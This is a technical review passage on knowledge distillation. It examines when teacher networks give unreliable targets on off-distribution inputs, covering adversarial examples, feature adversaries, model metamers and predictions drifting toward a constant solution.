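# Reliability of teacher representations on off-distribution inputs in knowledge distillation

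## What distillation asks of a teacher network

Knowledge distillation trains one neural network, the student, to reproduce what another network, the teacher, computes. Engineers use it mostly for compression, where a large model that is accurate but takes a lot of compute to run supplies the training targets for a small one. It can also transfer resistance to attacks from one model to another, or keep a pretrained model close to its old behavior while it is adapted to a new task. In that last case, the teacher is a frozen copy of the model before adaptation. A teacher is trained on one collection of data, but many distillation methods run it on other inputs, such as blurred photographs, images from another domain, synthetic images, or text that the student wrote. Even a good teacher may produce outputs on these inputs that are not worth copying.

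### Soft labels, temperature and the KL loss

An image classifier ends in a list of scores, one per class, known as logits. The softmax function turns the logits $z_k$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, normally 1. Suppose a teacher, given a photograph of a cat, computes logits of 5, 3 and 0 for the classes cat, fox and truck. At $T=1$ the probabilities are 0.876, 0.118 and 0.006. At $T=2$ they are 0.69, 0.25 and 0.06. A human label would record only "cat". The teacher's whole distribution, called a soft label, also indicates that this cat looks much more like a fox than like a truck.

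The higher temperature matters because a confident teacher's outputs encode that information in very small probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, give the example of a handwritten 2 that the teacher rates as having a one in a million chance of being a 3 and a one in a billion chance of being a 7, while for another 2 the order is reversed. The ratio of these probabilities reflects the shape of the digit, but at $T=1$ it has almost no effect on training. Teacher and student therefore both run at a raised temperature during distillation, and the student returns to $T=1$ afterwards.

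To compare the two distributions, most methods use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_T \,\|\, p_S) = \sum_k p_T(k)\,\log\frac{p_T(k)}{p_S(k)}$$

It is zero when student and teacher agree and positive otherwise. It is also asymmetric. The version above, with the teacher first, is the forward KL; swapping the two gives the reverse KL. Two imaginary students, set against the teacher's soft label at $T=2$, show the difference:

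| | cat | fox | truck | forward KL | reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| Student A | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Student B | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.49 |

Student A gives the fox almost no probability. The forward KL penalizes this heavily because it weights each class by the teacher's probability. Student B gives the truck 0.40, where the teacher gives it little, and the reverse KL penalizes that more because it weights by the student's probability. Zucchet and Linderman (2026) worked out in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* that a student that has converged under the forward KL has, on average, the teacher's entropy (its spread over the classes) plus the remaining KL, so it ends up less certain than the teacher. The reverse KL usually leaves the student more certain than the teacher, unless the teacher is very hard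 to match. Language-model developers often choose the reverse KL, notably in on-policy distillation, where the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token.

Both directions share the same optimum, a student identical to the teacher, errors included. No term in either loss depends on whether the teacher is right. Where true labels $y$ exist, one can add such a term:

$$L = \mathrm{CE}(p_S, y) + \lambda\, T^2\, \mathrm{KL}(p_T \,\|\, p_S)$$

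CE is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the labels, computed at $T=1$. The factor $T^2$ keeps the soft-label gradient from shrinking as the temperature rises. The gradient of the soft-label loss with respect to a student logit is the difference between the student's and teacher's probabilities divided by $T$. At high temperature that difference also shrinks in proportion to $1/T$, so the gradient scales as $1/T^2$. Hinton and colleagues showed that in this high-temperature limit, distillation amounts to minimizing the squared difference between the two sets of logits, provided each set has mean zero.

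The weight $\lambda$ sets how heavily training relies on the teacher. In *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation*, a review of the field, Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that if the teacher is more reliable on some inputs than on others, the weight should not be constant but a function $\lambda(x)$ that is larger where the teacher's signal is more reliable. That seems right, but it requires estimating the teacher's reliability on each input, which is difficult.

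### Copying hidden layers

Feature matching takes the student's targets from the teacher's intermediate layers. Each layer turns the network's input into a vector of activations, called a feature or representation. The student can learn to reproduce these vectors as well as, or instead of, the teacher's soft labels, which are its final outputs.

Romero, Ballas and colleagues (2014), in *FitNets*, introduced an early version, building on a 2014 draft of the soft-label method. They picked a middle layer of the teacher and a middle layer of the student and minimized

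$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\| h_T(x) - r(h_S(x)) \big\|^2$$

where $h_T$ and $h_S$ are the two feature vectors and $r$ is a small extra network, the regressor, which the method needs because the student's layer is usually narrower than the teacher's. Training went in two stages: first the student's lower half and the regressor, on the loss above, then the whole student on soft labels and true labels. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, a student with about 2.5 million parameters reached 91.61% accuracy against 90.18% for its teacher, which had about 9 million. When Romero and colleagues replaced the teacher's features in the first stage with the class labels, the second stage failed to train.

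Early results with soft labels were also encouraging. Rich Caruana and collaborators had already compressed large ensembles of models into single small ones. Hinton and colleagues trained a large network that made 67 errors on the test set of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A smaller network made 146 errors when trained on its own and 74 when trained with the large network's soft labels.

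Features are a riskier target than soft labels when the input is off-distribution. A soft label consists of non-negative numbers that sum to one whatever the input, while a feature vector has no such constraint on its direction and often none on its length. The squared distance between teacher and student features also counts every coordinate equally, including those that the teacher's final layer ignores. Fang and colleagues argue that feature matching works to the extent that the matched quantities hold transferable information and not artifacts of one teacher.

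### Inputs the teacher was not trained on

Written out in full, the distillation loss is an average over inputs drawn from some distribution $q$:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_T(x)\,\|\,p_S(x;\theta))\big]$$

The teacher was fitted on a distribution $P$, but $q$ can differ from $P$. Zucchet and Linderman stress that, for text, $q$ and the divergence can be chosen independently. The inputs need no labels because the teacher supplies the targets, and Hinton and colleagues had already noted that unlabeled data would work.

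A teacher network returns a well-formed answer for any input of the right size, and a confident soft label is no evidence that the input was familiar. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for images that people cannot recognize but that image classifiers label with 99.99% confidence, and found them easily. Those images were constructed for the purpose, but Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that high confidence is the usual behavior far from the data for a common family of networks, those whose output is a piecewise linear function of the input.

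Off-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlikely under the teacher's training distribution, reach the teacher in several ways:

- Natural shift: real data from another source, such as drawings given to a teacher trained on photographs.
- Corruption: noise, blur, fog, compression artifacts or lost contrast, usually with the original label still correct.
- Adversarial examples: small changes computed so as to make a particular model fail.
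- Generated inputs: the output of an image generator, blends of two images, or plain noise. Some of these have no correct label.
- Student-written text: a language model predicts each token from the prefix, the text so far, and a student's prefixes may contain errors and phrasings that the teacher's training text rarely did.

Some work describes such inputs as off-manifold, meaning away from the set that natural inputs occupy. How far an input is from natural ones can depend on whether distance is measured in input space or feature space. For example, an adversarial image is almost identical to a natural one pixel by pixel, but its features can be far from the natural image's features.

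The teacher's accuracy is only part of what matters in distillation, even when inputs differ only mildly from its training data. In *Beyond Dark Knowledge*, Medina, Honeine and colleagues (2026) gave teachers blends of two training images, a kind of input they had never encountered, and trained a small student on the resulting soft labels. They compared the teacher's prediction on each blend with the weighted average of its predictions on the two separate images. When the images were blended in nearly equal parts, the difference was larger than the entropy of the teacher's prediction, and they concluded that confusion dominates the signal there. Yet on the 100-class CIFAR-100 dataset, the student of their strongest teacher reached 86.30% accuracy with blended images, against 82.83% with unblended ones.

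Blending helped even a student without a teacher (79.52% to 81.05%), so part of the gain probably comes from the more varied inputs. The measure also treats the weighted average as the right answer, so a teacher that confidently labels a half-cat, half-truck image as a cat scores badly even though that label isn't plainly wrong.

### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

Much work on distillation uses adversarial examples. To make one from an image $x$ with label $y$, an attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that makes the model's loss $L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$ large, where $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters. The perturbation may not change any pixel value by more than a bound $\epsilon$. On CIFAR-10 the usual bound is 8 on the 0-to-255 scale of pixel values, or 8/255, a change that people hardly notice.

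The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the reference attack. In the notation of Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable Adversarial Distillation with Unreliable Teachers*, lightly adapted, one step is

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(x^{(t)} + \beta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x^{(t)}} L(\theta, x^{(t)}, y)\big)\Big)$$

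The gradient gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel raises the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by the same amount $\beta$. The projection $\Pi_{\epsilon}$ then clips any pixel that is more than $\epsilon$ from its original value. The attack usually starts from a random point within the bound and repeats the step. It is called projected gradient descent, although it increases the loss.

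Adversarial training puts this search inside the training loop:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximization looks for a perturbation that raises the current model's loss, and the outer minimization adjusts the model to withstand it. The inner problem is too hard to solve exactly, so PGD approximates the solution. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with seven PGD steps of size 2, and it classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. Robust accuracy, the accuracy on attacked images, is hard to interpret without knowing the attack and the bound on the perturbation. The network's robust accuracy was 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

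The figures also depend on which model the attacker used to compute the attack. Seven-step attacks computed on an independently trained copy of the network left the network's accuracy at 64.2%, and attacks computed on a copy trained only on clean images left it at 86.0%. An adversarial example fools the model it was made for more reliably than it fools others. Distillation involves two models, so it matters whether the attack was computed against the student or the teacher.

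Robust networks have improved a good deal since then. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy for the most robust CIFAR-10 model on a public leaderboard, at the same bound and under a stronger set of four attacks. But by Bunzel's count, adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models still average about 7.6 points less clean accuracy than ordinary networks of the same or the nearest architecture. A teacher that withstands attacks will therefore usually be somewhat less accurate on clean images.

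### What "reliable" can mean

Work on distillation calls a teacher reliable in at least three different senses, and a teacher can satisfy one while failing another.

In one sense, a teacher's features are reliable if the right answer can still be read from them. Testing this requires fitting a new, simple classifier to the features, because the teacher's own final layer may be what fails. An experiment by Hinton and colleagues shows this kind of failure, though in a student. They removed every 3 from the images used for distillation, and the student then misclassified 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set. Most of those errors came from the final layer's bias for the class 3, which training had set much too low. After they raised it, the student missed only 14. The network already had information about threes, but its final layer was suppressing it. They chose the new bias using the test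 set, so 14 is optimistic, but the drop is large enough to leave little doubt that the bias was the main cause.

Stability is another matter. Features are stable at $x$ if

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big\| h_T(x+\delta) - h_T(x) \big\|$$

is small, so that no permitted perturbation moves them far. Stability does not imply information. A network that computes the same vector for every image is perfectly stable and useless. Nor does instability imply that the information has gone, since features may shift a long way in a direction that has no bearing on the class.

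The teacher's targets also need to be useful to the particular student. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) sets up a two-class problem with one robust feature that the student can learn and another that it cannot represent. Even in this idealized setting, distillation fails when the teacher's supervision relies on the second feature. The construction proves that such failures are possible, but not that they are common. With the blended images of Medina and colleagues, by contrast, a target that seems to describe the input poorly still improves the student.

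A fully reliable target must carry correct information about the input that the student can use. Stability matters mainly because an unstable feature is likely to lose that information under attack.

### Two kinds of teacher-student gap

The phrase "teacher-student gap" is also ambiguous. It may refer to capacity, meaning what the two networks can compute. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and found that improving the teacher eventually made the student worse. They attribute this to a gap in learning capacity, which for them includes both the functions a student can represent and how well training can find them, so a gap in size is only a special case.

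Or it may refer to mismatch, the difference between what the two networks compute on the same input. Networks of the same size can still be mismatched. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) distilled a network into an identical architecture in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, and the two still often disagreed. Mismatch and capacity overlap, because Stanton and colleagues attribute the mismatch largely to optimization difficulties, which Busbridge and colleagues would count under capacity.

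Other papers use the terms even more broadly. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) applies "capacity gap" to differences in reasoning style as well as size, and *Discovering and Preserving Category Correlation Knowledge via Adaptive Reciprocal Knowledge Distillation* (2026) argues that the gap is fundamentally about whether representations are compatible.

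Neither gap measures the teacher's own error. Fang and colleagues rightly distinguish a teacher whose probabilities are poor to begin with, a student too limited to absorb them, and a teacher that degrades on shifted or synthetic inputs. If a student disagrees with its teacher on foggy photographs, the student may lack capacity, its training may have failed, or it may be right. Comparing the predictions with the true labels is the only way to tell these apart.

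## Images altered so that their features match another image

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) showed in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* that wrong features can look ordinary. They changed photographs by amounts that people hardly notice, and a classifier's features for each changed photograph then closely matched those of an unrelated picture. A distillation method therefore can't catch every bad target by checking each input for unusual teacher features.

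### Matching the features of a guide image

The method starts from two images. The source $I_s$ fixes what the result should look like, and the guide $I_g$ fixes what features it should have. The altered image solves

$$\min_{I}\ \big\|\phi_k(I)-\phi_k(I_g)\big\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|I-I_s\|_\infty < \delta$$

where $\phi_k(I)$ is the network's feature vector for $I$ at layer $k$, and $\delta$ limits how far any pixel value may move. PGD works under the same kind of bound, but here no class label appears in the objective. Sabour and colleagues call the results feature adversaries. They usually set $\delta$ to 10 on the 0-to-255 scale, slightly above the usual CIFAR-10 bound.

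Most of the tests used CaffeNet, a classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of labeled photographs. They matched features mainly at its FC7 layer, whose 4,096 activations the network uses to compute its class scores. In 100 random pairs of source and guide images, CaffeNet never assigned the altered image the source's class, and it assigned the guide's class in 95. Other networks, including AlexNet and GoogLeNet, assigned the guide's class in 97% to 100% of pairs.

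Distances in feature space are more informative than labels, because a label can flip after a small move across a decision boundary. Sabour and colleagues divided the distance between the altered image and the guide by the distance between the source and the guide, so a ratio of 1 means no progress and 0 means a perfect match. Across more than 20,000 pairs, with $\delta$ at only 5, the ratio fell below 0.8 in 99.9% of cases. At $\delta = 10$, it averaged 0.12 at FC7, compared with 0.66 at a layer near the input.

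The altered images also had nearly the same neighbors as their guides. In another 100 pairs on CaffeNet, the altered image and the guide shared all three nearest neighbors (not counting the guide itself) in 71% of cases and at least two in 95%. On the other five networks, they shared all three in 72% to 91% of cases.

A student that copied FC7 on such an image might learn to produce dog features for a photograph of a car. Giving the teacher a new final layer would probably not help much, because the features themselves are wrong.

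### Inliers among natural features

In 4,096 dimensions, a feature vector can be close to the guide's and still look unnatural, because it differs from the guide's in a direction that natural features never take. Sabour and colleagues ran two tests for this.

One test models the natural features around the guide by fitting probabilistic PCA to 15 of its 20 nearest neighbors, drawn at random. The resulting Gaussian distribution varies mostly along a few main directions, with a small, equal variance in all the others. It is centered on the guide, so a point displaced in a direction in which the neighbors hardly vary gets a low likelihood. For comparison, the test also scores the five remaining neighbors and the guide's 41st to 50th nearest neighbors. The altered features fit the local model well, at FC7 and at an earlier layer, whether the guide came from the training or the validation images.

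The local surface of natural features might be too curved for a Gaussian to fit, so the other test compares directions instead. With $x_1,\dots,x_m$ as the reference neighbors, $g$ as the guide's features and $z$ as the point under test, the angular consistency is

$$\Omega(z,g)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\langle x_i-z,\;x_i-g\rangle}{\|x_i-z\|\,\|x_i-g\|}$$

The score is the average cosine between the direction from $z$ to a neighbor and the direction from $g$ to the same neighbor. It equals 1 when $z$ coincides with the guide $g$. It drops when $z$ is far outside the cluster, because all the neighbors then lie in roughly the same direction from $z$. The altered features again scored like natural ones.

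Both tests are centered on the guide, and the optimization had already pushed the altered features toward it, so an image that matches its guide well enough will pass almost automatically. The comparison with other attacks is more informative. Sabour and colleagues also made adversarial images in the usual way, by optimizing for a wrong label, and a Gaussian around the nearest natural neighbor fitted those poorly. It also fitted poorly when they replaced the full optimization with a single gradient step toward the guide's features. This suggests that adversarial images do not generally have natural-looking features, but that an attacker can produce such features by optimizing for them.

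More recently, *GeoDetect* (2026) reports a similar result for ordinary attacks on CLIP-type models, which map images and captions into one feature space. Some methods use these models' features on attacked images as training targets. In the paper's tests, the features of attacked images had more of their energy in directions that clean images rarely use. A detector can use this difference, but a feature adversary is designed to avoid it. An outlier check on the teacher's features can therefore pass an image whose features indicate a dog when a person would see a car.

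An attacker can also design images to evade the detector. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies images that are heavily altered but that the model still gives their original label. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far features lie from those of a class relative to the class's normal spread, caught these images at first. When the attack's objective included that distance, detection fell to 0%, even for a second detector fitted on separate data. Such detectors may still be useful against accidental shift, which often shrinks features and involves no adversary.

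### Causes, failures and transfer

A common explanation of adversarial examples, that networks behave too much like linear functions, does not seem to cover feature adversaries. When Sabour and colleagues replaced the network with its linear approximation around the source and optimized against that, the images' distance to the guide never fell below 80% of its original value. Feature adversaries also don't depend on training on natural images. CaffeNet with random orthonormal weights gave the same average ratio of 0.12 at FC7 as the trained network, so the architecture is probably part of the cause.

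The method was unreliable on low-resolution images and hand-drawn characters, where the perturbation sometimes had to be large enough to show traces of the guide. It also often failed to match FC7 features in a copy of CaffeNet fine-tuned to recognize photographic styles, although matching the class scores still worked. Sabour and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning had distorted the general-purpose features. All their networks are old, and none had adversarial training, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a modern robust teacher would behave.

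Like other attacks, feature adversaries transfer only partly between networks. On average, other networks misclassified 54% of the images made for one network, but they usually didn't assign the guide's class. Some of these mistakes may be ordinary error, since networks of that generation misclassified roughly a third or more of unaltered ImageNet validation images. A separately trained teacher would thus often misclassify images made against its student, but its errors would usually differ from the student's. Disagreement between two networks might reveal some altered images, though an attacker could optimize against both.

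### Model metamers

A feature adversary looks like one image and has the features of another. Without the requirement that it look like the first image, the result can be unrecognizable. Vision scientists call two physically different stimuli metamers when people cannot tell them apart. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to neural networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. A model metamer is an input that produces nearly the same activations at a chosen layer as a natural image or sound.

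Each metamer started as noise. Gradient descent then adjusted its pixels for 24,000 steps to minimize $\|A-A'\|/\|A\|$, where $A$ and $A'$ are the activations for the natural image and the metamer at the layer being matched. A metamer was kept only if its activations matched the natural image's far more closely than the activations of random image pairs match each other, and if the network gave both images the same class. In the networks tested, every layer after the matched one receives nearly the same input for both images, so the activations in those layers match too.

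They then tested whether people could recognize the results, using 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 everyday categories. Participants saw a photograph or a metamer for 300 milliseconds, then a noise mask, and then picked one of 16 icons. Guessing would give about 6% correct, and people in an earlier laboratory pilot got about 89% of natural images right. Roughly 20 participants took part in each experiment.

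For all ten standard image classifiers, people classified metamers less accurately as the matched layer got later, and they were close to guessing at the last layers. The networks still classified the metamers as they did the originals. Many late-layer metamers looked like noise. Networks trained without labels gave similar results, as did networks trained to recognize spoken words.

A teacher can therefore return the features of a real dog for an image in which nobody would see a dog. Later layers can't correct this because the two inputs have the same features, and a student that copies those features gets the same target for both. Feature adversaries and metamers are different weaknesses, however. Feather and colleagues compared two modified versions of AlexNet that resisted feature adversaries about equally well, but found that one had much more recognizable metamers than the other.

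Gradient descent from noise does not sample metamers evenly, so the experiment does not show how common unrecognizable ones are. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, come closer to answering that, using labels instead of features. They collected images that a CIFAR-10 classifier assigned to a class with more than 90% confidence, starting each search from random noise. With $\lambda_j$ as the variance of these images along their $j$-th principal direction, they measured the effective number of dimensions:

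$$d=\frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

For an ordinary classifier, the estimated dimension was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural images of one class. The high figure partly reflects the random starting points, because the searches barely had to move from them. This shows that almost any noise image is close to one that the classifier confidently labels a cat. For the most robust classifiers, the figure was about 250, but most samples still looked like noise, with recognizable animals in only a few classes.

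### What adversarial training changes

Feather and colleagues found that adversarial training also made metamers easier for people to recognize. The improvement over the standard model was significant for every adversarially trained image model they tested, but people still recognized late-layer metamers from these models less well than natural images. Training with random perturbations of the same size did not produce the improvement.

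Across 26 image models, robustness and metamer recognizability had a correlation of 0.73, but most of it came from the gap between models with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained models, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. These data do not support the conclusion that a teacher's features agree more with human perception as its robustness increases.

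In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) searched for images that differ as much as possible from a reference at one layer while roughly preserving the response of an output unit. Twenty-five people sorted the images into 12 categories. They recognized images from an adversarially trained network more often than those from a standard one, but the advantage narrowed when the search maximized differences at deeper layers. That network was trained against perturbations with a bounded Euclidean length. For a network trained with a per-pixel bound instead, recognition did not decline with depth, although other networks, rather than people, classified those images. The search also used an image generator that favors natural-looking pictures, so these results are not directly comparable with metamers made from noise.

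### Metamers shared by several networks

Feather and colleagues also tested each network's metamers on other networks. These other networks mostly failed to recognize late-layer metamers from a standard ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, but did better with those from adversarially trained versions. How well other networks recognized a set of metamers strongly predicted how well people did. Much of what a standard network ignores therefore seems specific to that network and not required by the task.

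If so, an input that matches a natural image in several networks at once should be easier to recognize. In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tested this by switching between networks every ten steps while optimizing a single image. About 25 networks not used in the optimization then classified the resulting images. Their average accuracy was 0.419 for metamers matched about 80% of the way through the networks, compared with less than 0.2 in most earlier experiments.

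The gain depended on the architecture. Groups of convolutional networks, which build their features from small local patches, produced recognizable metamers even at late layers, but groups of transformers, which can combine information from the whole image at every layer, did not. Adversarially trained transformers produced images that looked natural but that other networks still recognized poorly. The convolutional result gives some reason to trust a distillation target more when several different teachers support it. However, Lukas and colleagues used networks to judge the images and did not run a distillation experiment.

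### On-manifold and off-manifold examples

Researchers often explain adversarial examples as images that have left the manifold of natural images, which they assume is a low-dimensional surface. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) tested this in input space in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*. They generated images of the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts, with random shifts, rotations and changes of size and slant, so that they knew the manifold exactly. For almost every attacked image, the nearest point on the manifold was the original image, so the attack had moved the image away from the manifold at nearly a right angle. They found the same for handwritten characters, using a rough approximation of the manifold.

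Adversarial examples also exist on the manifold. Stutz and colleagues define one as an altered image $\tilde{x}$ that the classifier $f$ gets wrong although its true label $y$ is still the most likely one:

$$f(\tilde{x})\neq y \quad\text{but}\quad p(y\mid\tilde{x})>p(y'\mid\tilde{x})\ \text{ for all } y'\neq y$$

Here $p$ is the true distribution of the data. They found such images by perturbing the inputs of an image generator instead of the pixels, which changed the content in meaningful ways, for example by removing the tail of a handwritten 8. More training data lowered the success rate of these attacks along with the ordinary test error, but hardly changed the success rate of ordinary attacks. They conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalization errors, the mistakes that any imperfect classifier makes on natural inputs.

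These results concern input space only. The table adds where the features of each kind of input lie:

| Kind of input | Input space | Feature space |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attack on the label | off the manifold | usually off it |
| Feature adversary | probably off it | close to the guide's natural features |
| Late-layer metamer that looks like noise | far off it | nearly the same as a natural image's features |
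| On-manifold adversarial example | on it, or close to it | not established |

The input-space entry for feature adversaries is inferred, because Stutz and colleagues measured only attacks on the label. The perturbations in feature adversaries show little visible structure and no trace of the guide image, so they are unlikely to follow the manifold of natural images.

Whether an input is off-manifold does not determine whether a check on the teacher's features would flag it. A check in input space could in principle catch feature adversaries and noise-like metamers, but it needs a good model of natural images, and Stutz and colleagues knew the manifold exactly only for their synthetic letters. Even a perfect input-space check would miss on-manifold errors. Ordinary adversarial training may not remove these errors either, since *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial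 Examples* (2022) concludes that it concentrates on off-manifold directions and neglects on-manifold ones. Stutz and colleagues found that these errors can be reduced by making the classifier generalize better, either with more training data or by training on on-manifold examples. The second method helped most on the synthetic letters and less on real images, where the generator only approximated the manifold.

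## Features that shrink as inputs move away from the training data

Many off-distribution inputs that reach a teacher, such as noisy photographs or sketches, tend to affect a network differently from feature adversaries and metamers, which are found by search. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that as inputs move away from the training data, a network's predictions often drift toward one fixed answer, and the signal passing through its later layers gets weaker.

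### The best prediction that ignores the input

The fixed answer is close to what they call the optimal constant solution (OCS). This is the output with the lowest average training loss among those that are the same for every input:

$$f^*_{\text{const}} = \arg\min_{f}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(f, y_i)$$

The best constant output depends on the loss. For cross-entropy, it is the class frequencies of the training set. If half the training images show cats, 30% show foxes and 20% show trucks, a classifier that receives no image does best by always predicting 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. For squared error, it is the average target. For regression networks that predict both a mean and a spread using a Gaussian likelihood loss, it is the mean and spread of all the training labels.

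### Eight datasets and a score for shift

Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets with these three losses and tested them on shifted versions. The shifted data included corrupted CIFAR-10 images, sketches and artistic renditions of ImageNet classes, skin images from patients in another country, blurred faces, and Amazon reviews by different users. The image models were convolutional networks, and the review model was a transformer.

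To put these shifts on one scale, they trained a simple classifier to tell the shifted data from the training data. They scored each shift by the average probability the classifier gave to shifted examples being shifted, so 0.5 means the two sets look the same and 1 means they are perfectly separable. They then measured how far the predictions were from the OCS, using KL divergence or, for the squared-error models, squared distance.

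Predictions were closer to the OCS when the score was higher, and this held for all three losses. The Gaussian models help rule out the simpler explanation that all outputs just shrink toward zero. That would also make a classifier look less certain, but the spread that the Gaussian models predicted grew with the shift.

The evidence is weaker for transformers than for convolutional networks. It comes only from the reviews, and Kang and colleagues kept only the shifted reviews that the model had misclassified, to amplify the shift. Models tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection would probably have moved the predictions toward the OCS even without a shift. The score also measures how easy two datasets are to tell apart, which does not always match how hard the new one is for the network. Kang and colleagues point out that a subset of the training data with one distinctive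 trait would score high even though the network handles it well.

The OCS is a cautious answer only for some training objectives. In another experiment, CIFAR-10 networks predicted a reward for each action: +1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Always naming the same class would be right one time in ten and earn −3.5 on average, so the best constant policy is to abstain. As the images got noisier, abstaining more often had the highest predicted reward. An ordinary classifier on the same task almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the correct answer in its training data.

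### How the signal weakens

A layer multiplies the incoming feature vector $\phi(x)$ by a weight matrix $W$ and adds a bias vector $b$. After training, $W$ responds strongly to only a few directions, and the features of training inputs lie mostly along them. Kang and colleagues measured the share of a feature vector's squared length in these directions:

$$\frac{\|V^\top \phi(x)\|^2}{\|\phi(x)\|^2}$$

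The columns of $V$ are the top singular vectors of $W$, the directions it amplifies most. The share fell with further rotation of handwritten digits and with more noise in CIFAR-10 images.

The product $W\phi(x)$ then gets smaller, because $W$ barely responds to the rest of the vector. The next layer receives a weaker signal that again overlaps less with that layer's main directions, so the signal shrinks further with depth. The biases don't depend on the input, so they make up a growing share of the output. To find out what the biases produce on their own, Kang and colleagues set the product to zero at a late layer and ran the remaining layers. The result closely matched the OCS.

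The same pattern appeared in a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet and tested on sketches and renditions, and in smaller networks with batch normalization, layer normalization or neither.

A small example shows the effect on a soft label. Suppose the final layer's biases are the logarithms of the class frequencies $\pi_k$ above, and that for a photograph of a fox the product of weights and features adds $c = (1, 4, 0)$ to the logits for cat, fox and truck. If the feature vector shrinks to a fraction $s$ of its length, these contributions shrink equally:

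$$p_k = \frac{\pi_k\, e^{s c_k}}{\sum_j \pi_j\, e^{s c_j}}$$

| Feature length $s$ | cat | fox | truck | KL from the class frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |

The prediction first becomes uncertain and then, below about $s = 0.17$, changes to cat, the most common class. If the classes were equally common, their order would never change.

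Shortening the final feature vector $h$ affects the softmax much like raising its temperature $T$. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) made this point in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* by writing each logit as $\|w_k\|\,\|h\|\cos\theta_k$, where $w_k$ is the weight vector for class $k$ and $\theta_k$ is the angle between $w_k$ and $h$. Leaving biases aside, halving $\|h\|$ has the same effect as doubling $T$. The angle also matters because it reflects whether the features occur in a familiar combination. In the paper's tests on image datasets unrelated to the training data, both $\|h\|$ and the largest cosine tended to fall.

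### What the theorem proves

As a simplified case, Kang and colleagues also analyzed deep ReLU networks without biases, trained on two classes with infinitely small gradient steps until they fit the data. These networks are homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. When the networks are deep and wide enough, training favors weight matrices close to rank one, so each layer responds mainly to a single direction.

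The theorem says that if, at some layer, the shifted inputs' features have an average component of at most $\epsilon$ along that direction, the output is bounded by

$$\mathbb{E}\,|f(x)| \;\lesssim\; C_0\Big(\epsilon + C_2^{-1/L}\sqrt{\tfrac{L+1}{L}}\Big)$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $C_0$ and $C_2$ are constants. A companion result shows that features of training inputs must keep a certain average length if the network is to fit its data.

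The theorem does not prove that shifted inputs miss the favored direction. Kang and colleagues consider this likely because training never optimizes the network for such inputs, and their measurements support it. The bound is also loose. For a fixed $C_2$, its second term approaches 1 as the network gets deeper, and the network is assumed to fit its training data by a margin of only 1. The bound therefore does not guarantee a small output in a very deep network, even with $\epsilon = 0$.

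When a single bias is added to the final layer, training makes it proportional to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the training points that the network fits by the smallest margin. This bias matches the OCS only if those points have about the same class balance as the whole training set.

### Growing confidence far from the data

The older theorem of Hein and colleagues seems to contradict all this. They multiplied an input $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$. A ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many regions and is linear, apart from a constant, within each. Beyond some $\alpha$, the point $\alpha x$ stays in one region for good, and each logit becomes

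$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\,\langle v_k, x\rangle + a_k$$

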